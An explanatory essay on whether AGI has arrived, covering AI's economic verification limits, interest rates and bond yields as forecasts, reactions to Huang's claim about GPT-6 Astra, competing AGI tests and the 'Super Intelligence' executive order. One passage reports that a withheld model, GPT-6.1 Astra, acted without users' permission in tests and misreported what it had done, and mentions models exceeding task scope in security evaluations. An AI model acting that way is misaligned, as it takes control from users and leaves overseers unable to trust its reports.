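They think this explains why AI caught on first for chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. As agents take on longer work, more of it moves into the runaway risk zone, where firms can produce far more than they can check.

Suppose a firm's staff can check 200 reports a week and its AI system writes 1,000. The firm sells all of them for $300 each, including the 800 that nobody has checked. If 2 percent of the unchecked reports contain a mistake that costs someone $20,000, those reports bring in $240,000 and cause expected losses of $320,000. If customers bear half of the losses, the firm still makes $80,000 on them. The sales appear immediately, but the mistakes may take years to surface, so the firm would look excellent to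 an investor who measured either labour replaced or output added.

The savings can also be misleading. People usually learn to judge work by doing simpler versions of it, so a firm that automates its entry-level jobs may later run short of experienced people to check the AI. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop".

This is a theory, and it assumes that checking will remain slow. Programmers already check some code with automatic tests, and mathematicians can verify formal proofs by computer. Catalini and colleagues reply that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the two can share blind spots. The Remote Labor Index offers some support for this, since an AI judge accepted nearly three times as much of one model's freelance work as people did.

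Catalini and colleagues advise investors to fund reliable data on whether work is correct, tools for monitoring agents, and companies that can insure the results. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) calls this last business "liability-as-a-service". For example, an AI accounting company might pay the penalty if its software got a customer's tax return wrong. An investor would learn more about the software's reliability from the price the company charged for that promise than from the number of returns the software completed.

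### Who has to decide, and how early?

Labour and output data also arrive late. A data centre takes about two years to build, according to *AI in 2026*, so a company that waits for AI to change the national employment figures before it starts building will open its data centre at least two years after they change. By the time savings from AI appear in a company's accounts, other investors can see them too. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin points out that stock prices depend on what investors expect over the next 10 or 20 years.

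Anyone who needs early warning therefore has to look at what AI systems can do, without waiting for firms to use them. This doesn't require a definition of AGI. A narrower threshold, such as completing month-long software projects without help, would be more useful to a company planning a data centre, because it is easier to test and more clearly connected to demand for computing power.

What to watch also depends on how someone is exposed to AI.

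| | Income depends mostly on | What to watch | When the label matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | The cost of each acceptable piece of work, and rivals' prices | Hours saved after checking and corrections | Rarely |
| Shareholder in an AI company | Revenue, running costs and competition | Renewals and profit margins | When a contract mentions AGI |
| Chip supplier | Orders for new data centres | Customers' spending plans and ability to pay | When customers order because they expect AGI |
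| Bondholder | Interest rates, inflation and public finances | Expected economic growth | Rarely, since faster growth has the same effect whatever the cause |

A chip supplier can prosper before AI has replaced any workers. *AI in 2026* contrasts the tens of billions of dollars a year that final users spent on AI with the trillions that companies planned to invest over five years. Much of that investment is a bet on future demand. If customers no longer expected AGI to arrive soon, they might cancel chip orders even while AI was replacing workers as quickly as before. A chip supplier therefore has reason to care what its customers mean by AGI and when they expect it, even if the supplier considers the term meaningless.

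One company can be in several of these positions at once. After the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft sold OpenAI computing power, received part of its revenue and owned about 27 percent of the company. If a verdict of AGI had ended the revenue payments, Microsoft would have recovered about 27 cents of each lost dollar through its shares.

### Interest rates as a forecast

Bond prices may reveal whether investors as a group expect AI to transform the economy. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, consider two scenarios, one in which AI raises global growth above 30 percent a year and one in which it causes human extinction. People who expected to be much richer soon would have less reason to save, and so would people who expected to be dead. With fewer savings available, borrowers would have to pay more. The standard formula, called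 the Ramsey rule, is

r = ρ + θg

- r is the *real interest rate*, which is the rate after subtracting inflation.
- ρ is how much people discount the future, including because they might not live to see it.
- θ is how strongly people prefer steady consumption to having little now and a lot later.
- g is the expected growth rate of consumption.

In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues used ρ = 1 percent and θ = 1. The real rate is then 1 + 2 = 3 percent if people are certain of 2 percent growth, and 31 percent if they are certain of 30 percent growth. Real rates in their data never exceeded 5 percent, and the American 30-year real rate was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or the market was badly wrong. They also found that higher real rates in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia tended to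 precede faster growth, though the periods overlap and other causes may be involved.

Investors aren't certain, however, and their uncertainty matters a great deal. Suppose growth will be 2 percent for ten years and then either stay there or jump to 30 percent for the next 20. A bond pays $1, adjusted for inflation, after 30 years. With the same ρ and θ and continuous compounding, that dollar is worth 41 cents today if growth stays at 2 percent. If growth jumps, it is worth less than a fifth of a cent, because people will be so rich that another dollar hardly matters to them. The bond's price is the average of the two values, weighted by their probabilities.

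| Chance of explosive growth | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.6% |
| 100% | 21.7% |

The rate rises slowly at first because nearly all the bond's value comes from the future in which growth stays ordinary. A 10 percent chance of extinction would have almost the same effect as a 10 percent chance of explosive growth.

In March 2026 Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75 percent, about 1.15 points higher than at the end of 2022. In the example above, a rise of that size would take the chance of explosive growth from zero to about 29 percent. Central banks' fight against inflation and heavy borrowing by technology companies probably explain much of the actual rise, so it would be reckless to infer that chance from it. But the example shows that a low real rate is evidence against near-certainty of explosive growth, not against a one-in-four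 chance. Halperin uses the test only to rule out a strong expectation of extreme growth, and says that even an expectation of 5 percent growth would be hard to detect. Roytburg says a survey he helped run found that most people expect AI to add about half a percentage point to growth.

The formula also assumes that people would value extra money much less once they were richer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". For instance, if people expected AI to produce treatments that added decades to their lives, they might save more to pay for those treatments, which would lower interest rates.

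The effect on interest rates also depends on who gets the gains. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) assumes that wealthier households will control more of the AI labour, and finds that interest rates rise substantially before transformative AI arrives. In a later model, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), he finds that the safe interest rate could fall almost to zero while growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. The gains in that model go mainly to people who own risky assets, and the people who set the price of safe bonds can expect to become poorer. Whether interest rates rise or fall therefore depends on assumptions that nobody can yet check.

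### Why yields fall when new models appear

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied what happened to US government bonds around major releases by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In the July 2026 revision, which covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. (A bond's *yield* is the annual return a buyer gets at the current price, so it falls when the price rises.)

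To test whether this was chance, they picked random dates in the same years 5,000 times and measured the changes around them. After allowing for the number of bonds they tested, the probability of a result this extreme arising by chance was 3.9 percent within 15 trading days either side of a release, and 13.2 percent within 30 days. The evidence that the fall lasted is therefore weaker than the evidence that it happened at all.

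By the Ramsey rule with θ = 2, the average release reduced expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Alternatively, it reduced the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, by 0.098 points. Halperin told Roytburg that the pattern suggests the market "has been disappointed" on average.

The details don't fit that reading well. Andrews and Farboodi divided the releases according to whether the Metaculus forecast for the "first general AI system" moved earlier or later, so even this study of bond prices depends on Metaculus's definition of AGI. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected AGI sooner, when disappointment should have been least likely. The market might still have expected more from those releases than the forecasters did. In the 2026 revision, Andrews and Farboodi write that what the falls imply about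 growth depends on the economic model.

Another explanation is that AI makes government debt safer. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung and Paron point out that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises spending. They estimate that if annual productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points higher, US government debt would be worth $1.3 trillion more, or about 4 percent. If the market fully priced this in, yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points. This figure is rough (they give 1.01 elsewhere in the piece), and it assumes that Congress wouldn't spend the extra revenue on tax cuts, as it did in the early 2000s. PIMCO, a large bond investor that would profit from lower interest rates, also expects that AI may reduce them for some years by improving the outlook for public finances and increasing demand for safe assets.

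In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell around releases of models that companies keep to themselves but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. If that holds up, investors may be reacting to who will profit from AI as well as to how fast it is improving.

### What happened when Huang declared AGI

Huang made his claim about Astra on Sunday 6 September, and American markets reopened on Tuesday after a public holiday. Roytburg reports that Nvidia's shares fell 2 percent that day, while SoftBank's rose 2 percent and those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15 percent. She concludes that investors either didn't believe Huang or had already priced in AGI.

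Luria instead argues that the companies with the closest ties to OpenAI gained because Astra put OpenAI back in the lead, and that traders sold Nvidia, which many thought too big to keep growing, to buy their shares. By this account, investors were reacting to which company had the best model and ignoring whether that model was AGI.

Halperin thinks share prices are a poor guide in any case, because they reflect competition, risk and interest rates as well as expected profits. A simple formula for the price of a share is D / (R − G), where D is next year's dividend, R is the return that investors require and G is the growth rate of dividends. With a dividend of $5, a required return of 8 percent and growth of 3 percent, the share is worth $100. Suppose AI raises growth by one percentage point. If interest rates and the required return rise by one point as a result, the share is still worth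 $100, but if they rise by two points, its price falls to $83. Nvidia's shares could therefore fall even if investors believe that AI will make the economy grow faster.

One day's trading isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, especially since OpenAI had released Astra only three days before Huang's post. A declaration of AGI without a new model release would be a better test. When Huang made a similar claim on Fridman's podcast in March, Nvidia's shares fell by 0.3 percent.

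## Has AGI been reached, and who could say so?

Huang's post didn't define AGI, and neither the post nor share prices could show whether he was right. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had made a similar claim three days earlier without naming a test. GPT-6 Astra meets some published definitions of AGI but not others, and nobody has the authority to choose between them. The US government has since made the vocabulary more confusing by ordering its agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence".

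### What Brockman and Huang claimed

OpenAI presented Astra to reporters on 3 September 2026. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes Brockman telling them it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He expected people to look back in a couple of years and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model." In an interview quoted by AGI Society, the researchers' organisation behind the annual AGI conference, he said more directly, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

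Huang wrote "AGI has arrived" on X on 6 September. He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas (The Next Web, 2026). Lochmiller had called Abilene "the birthplace of AGI". Huang added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. Both men had a commercial interest in the claim. That is a good reason to want a test that somebody else could run, although it doesn't make the claim false.

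Brockman cited as evidence Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score and how fast it fills in forms and works through spreadsheets. But he didn't say what score, or how much office work, would amount to AGI, so no result could have proved him wrong. His chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term".

Gary Marcus responded within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that she didn't believe Astra had achieved AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Her reason supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody can show whether Astra is AGI.

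### Which tests Astra has taken

AGI Society responded on 10 September by comparing Astra with tests that researchers have proposed. It first conceded that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted.

| Evidence | Tests and results |
|---|---|
| Astra's own results, near the maximum | FrontierMath Tier 4 (97.6%); ARC-AGI-3 (99.9%, or 62.7% with the Standard harness) |
| Astra's own results, well below the maximum | OSWorld 2.0 (72.6%); Agents' Last Exam (59.3%); Terminal-Bench 4.0 (57.9%); Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (57.2%); AutomationBench (41.4%) |
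| Results from earlier GPT models | Turing's imitation game; the Lovelace Test |
| Result from a stronger, unreleased OpenAI model | A proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics |
| No direct result | Tests that need a body, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar house |

For the two tests in the first row, "passed" means only that Astra has little room left to improve. Neither test sets a score that would count as AGI. Most of the other scores come from OpenAI itself.

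The imitation game is Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine has to create something its designers can't explain from how they built it. AGI Society cites evidence from earlier GPT models for both tests. That evidence may not apply to Astra, because newer models are sometimes worse than older ones at particular tasks. Live Science reports that Artificial Analysis found Astra weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

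The Navier–Stokes result, which OpenAI announced within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, is even weaker evidence about Astra. By OpenAI's account, a different model produced the proof, and Astra only put it into computer-checkable form and verified it. Other mathematicians still had to scrutinise the result when AGI Society wrote.

Adding up the achievements of several systems would make AGI far too easy to reach. Suppose model A passes tests 1 to 5 out of ten, model B passes tests 4 to 8 and model C passes tests 6 to 10. Together they pass all ten, but each passes only five, and none could do a job that requires the abilities in both tests 1 and 10. By the same method, a chess program, a calculator and a translation program would have counted as partway to general intelligence decades ago. A developer could connect the three models and test them as one system, but it might fail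 if, for example, model A didn't send a problem to model C when necessary.

Combining results from several systems makes more sense for economic definitions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes these as covering a system or a collection of systems. An employer whose accounts are correct has no reason to care whether one model or six prepared them.

### Eight tasks out of ten

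When Marcus replied to Huang, he referred to a test that he had devised with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, as part of a bet about where AI would be at the end of 2027. It has ten tasks:

- follow a new film, and read a new novel, well enough to answer questions about the plot and the characters' motives (two tasks);
- write short biographies, and legal briefs, without making anything up (two tasks);
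- learn a new video game within hours;
- write more than 10,000 lines of reliable code from a description in ordinary language;
- convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check;
- with little or no human help, write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize (three tasks).

Marcus and Brundage would accept success at eight or more of the tasks as strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results are relevant to the video-game task, and its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the proof-conversion task, but neither is enough to pass.

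Forrester, a consultancy, objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. Three of the ten tasks support this objection because they are at the level of the world's top prizes, and a system that did all seven of the others would still fail. Almost no human could do eight. The test is therefore a reasonable way to confirm AGI but a poor way to rule it out, since a machine could fail it and still match most people at most things.

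Forrester also accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which only requires matching a well-educated adult. But that definition wouldn't vindicate Huang, since nobody seems to have published Astra's score on it.

### The case that AGI is here

The best argument for Brockman and Huang's view is that AI can now do a wide range of things well. The language models of 2023 could already attempt almost anything. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains access to an open-ended range of other abilities. But those models did many things badly, whereas Astra plays unfamiliar games more efficiently than most people, solves mathematics problems that most mathematicians could not, and operates a computer well enough to do many office jobs.

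It still fails at plenty of tasks, but so does everyone, which is why *Levels of AGI* doesn't require success at all of them.

Some objections to calling Astra AGI are weaker than they sound. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do alone, and that it lacks a creative spark. If AGI means matching people, a machine that can do what an AI researcher does, but faster, has come a long way towards it. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, set a superhuman standard when he said that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than a person reads and would reason much better than people do.

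An opinion piece on the Argentine news site Infobae distinguishes "functional" AGI, which does well-defined tasks while a person watches, from "robust" AGI, which an employer could leave to work unsupervised. The writer, who installs AI agents for a living, thinks that the evidence now supports the more modest claim of functional AGI and that Brockman probably meant this.

### The case that it isn't

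An employee also has to learn from the job. A new assistant who is corrected for sending an invoice to the wrong department on Monday should do better on Friday, and much better after a year. Developers normally freeze a model's parameters before releasing it, so it can improve in this way only by rereading saved notes. Researchers call the missing ability *continual learning*. ARC-AGI-3 shows that Astra can learn the rules of a small game while playing it, but it doesn't test whether the model gets better at a job over months.

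Reliability is also a problem. The Infobae writer describes an agent that finished several days' work in an hour and misread a two-line instruction the next morning. In internal tests, OpenAI measured Astra's rate of made-up statements at 4.2 percent, down from 12.2 percent for Sol, while Artificial Analysis measured 51 percent, down from 92 percent. Figures so far apart must come from very different tests, so an employer can't tell from either one how often Astra would invent something in ordinary work. But both suggest that it makes things up much less often than Sol did.

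The evidence on unsupervised work is mixed. On 28 September OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Infobae, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that in tests it sometimes went ahead without asking the user's permission and didn't always report accurately what it had done. A human assistant could be dismissed for that. But this behavior doesn't count against the released Astra, just as another model's proof doesn't count in its favor. OpenAI says that the released model never exceeded the scope of its task in security evaluations, while Sol did so in almost half of the cases. Those are the company's own tests, and passing them doesn't show that a model can run an office well.

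Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if researchers couldn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. His prediction is probably right, but he didn't name such a task.

It is also difficult for Brockman to explain why Astra, in particular, would be the model that reached AGI. On Artificial Analysis's general index it scored 61, the same as Sol, according to Live Science, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher. Astra is ahead on Epoch AI's index and ARC-AGI-3, however. Someone who dates AGI to September 2026 is therefore relying on particular abilities, and should say which ones.

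The case that AGI has been reached is strong if completing well-specified tasks is enough. But if AGI has to be able to replace a worker, the case against seems stronger, because Astra's published results include little evidence about months of unsupervised work.

### Facts and words

Some of these disagreements would disappear if people ran the right experiment. Others would remain even if everyone knew exactly what Astra could do.

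| Disagreement | About | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does Astra get better at a job over several months? | Facts | A long trial in which people correct its mistakes |
| Can an employer leave it alone with a project? | Facts | Real projects, with a count of unauthorised actions and hidden errors |
| Are there easy things that most children can do and it can't? | Facts | A single example |
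| Does AGI have to learn from as little data as a person? | The word | Choosing a definition |
| Does AGI have to do physical work? | The word | Choosing a definition |
| How many failures does "most tasks" allow? | The word | Choosing a number |

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* uses the same facts to test a sample claim against several definitions. The claim is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It held only under definitions based on performance, and failed under Google DeepMind's levels, psychological testing and Chollet's learning efficiency. Under economic definitions the answer depended on evidence of labour substitution, which the claim didn't include. The facts came from 2024 and 2025, and the verdict on learning efficiency would be harder to defend after Astra's results.

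### Is the term worth keeping?

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks "AGI" stopped being useful as early as 2022. She calls it a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When AI could only filter spam or read zip codes, all of those ideas were so far off that people who used the word had roughly the same direction in mind. Today's systems are past some people's definitions and well short of others'. One person may use the word to mean a chatbot with tools, and another to mean AI that could run civilisation without people. Toner would rather name the milestone that is supposed to change everything, such as fully automated AI research or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

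Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares AGI to a destination whose borders blur only when you get close. A driver can set off for London without deciding where London begins. On this view, people should expect arguments about what counts as AGI when AI gets close to it, and those arguments don't show that the term was a mistake. Irving could also reply to Toner that her milestones will blur in the same way. Companies will disagree about whether AI research is "fully" automated if one person still approves the budget. Toner's best answer is that people who agreed on AGI as a goal may have had very different capabilities in mind, and that once AI gets close, only specific milestones are useful.

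The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that AGI is a milestone. They argue that no level of capability brings sudden economic effects, because organisations take years or decades to adopt a technology and change how they work. This objection also applies to Toner's milestones. It is less convincing against automated AI research, which could begin inside a few companies that are eager to adopt it. Another reply, based on Irving's comparison, is that a gradual border can still separate very different places. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that there is little reason to watch for the border if crossing it brings no noticeable change.

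*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* starts from the fact that laws and contracts may refer to AGI whether or not the term is a good one. It proposes rating any definition as low, partial or high on five questions:

1. Could competent people agree on the result of a test?
2. Does the definition require breadth that the claimant can't adjust afterwards?
3. Does it make clear whether the system must act autonomously?
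4. Does it specify whom or what the system has to match?
5. Will the rule mean the same thing in later years?

OpenAI's Charter is rated "partial" on all five criteria. A separate audit asks who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether anyone can appeal, and who may change the rule. For Huang's post, it would show that a supplier of the chips announced the result himself, with no written rule and no way to appeal.

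This approach offers a good reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, which is that AGI's arrival can matter a great deal under a contract even if nothing happens in the economy that day, as Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI showed. Toner could respond that contracts should name a specific capability, which the framework allows. The framework also allows the kind of vagueness that Irving defends, on the grounds that people who only want a shared vocabulary can tolerate more of it than a judge can. Its weakness is that one person chose the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration, so nobody knows whether other users would reach the same ratings.

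Todd gives a reason to reserve the term "AGI" for a high standard. AI narrower than people is a tool that makes them more productive, while AI that can do nearly everything they do is more like an addition to the workforce. He worries that if people call today's systems AGI, others will see how little has changed and conclude that AGI was never a big deal.

None of these writers gives anyone the power to declare AGI. ARC Prize can certify a score on its own games, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel can resolve its own forecasting question. The expert panel in Microsoft and OpenAI's 2025 agreement came closest to having that power, but its verdict would have bound only the two companies.

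### The US government's "Super Intelligence"

In an executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House), President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The order began to give legal force to a term other than "AGI". The stated reason for the change was that today's systems do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which reprints the order, suggests that the aim was to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI.

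The order renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" but kept the definition in federal law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. Spam filters meet that definition, so they now officially count as super intelligence. Toner had recommended "superintelligence" for AI far smarter than people, because such AI was still distant enough for the word to be useful. A reader had warned her that misleading definitions of the word were already appearing.

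Six days before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, uses a third meaning of the term, which includes systems that merely match people.

| | What counts as superintelligence | A spam filter? | Astra? |
|---|---|---|---|
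| Executive order | Anything that federal law calls AI | Yes | Yes |
| Sanders and Casar | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | No | Disputed |
| Toner | AI far smarter than people in most or all ways | No | No |

Many researchers use "AGI" to mean something close to matching people across a broad range of tasks. If the bill became law, Huang's claim about Astra could therefore become evidence of a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

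Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence and consider whether it should modify, expand or replace the existing statutory definition of AI. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's guide to the order, explains that only Congress can change the statute and that the White House doesn't have to publish the proposal. There seems to be no public report that the adviser submitted one by the deadline.

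The argument over the name continued. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" the day after Trump signed. In October Trump called people who used the old term "THE ENEMY". On the day of the deadline he said that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would "soon be making that term mandatory", according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*, but he didn't explain who would have to use it. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found in December that agencies were mostly complying but still mixed the two terms. For example, the Department of Energy announced awards for "Super Intelligence" in science, and half of the projects listed had "AI" in their names.

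Congress is unlikely to adopt the president's wording soon. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promised that from next year Congress would use "SI" only for a leading language model at or near "the high bar of super intelligence", but he didn't say how high that bar is.
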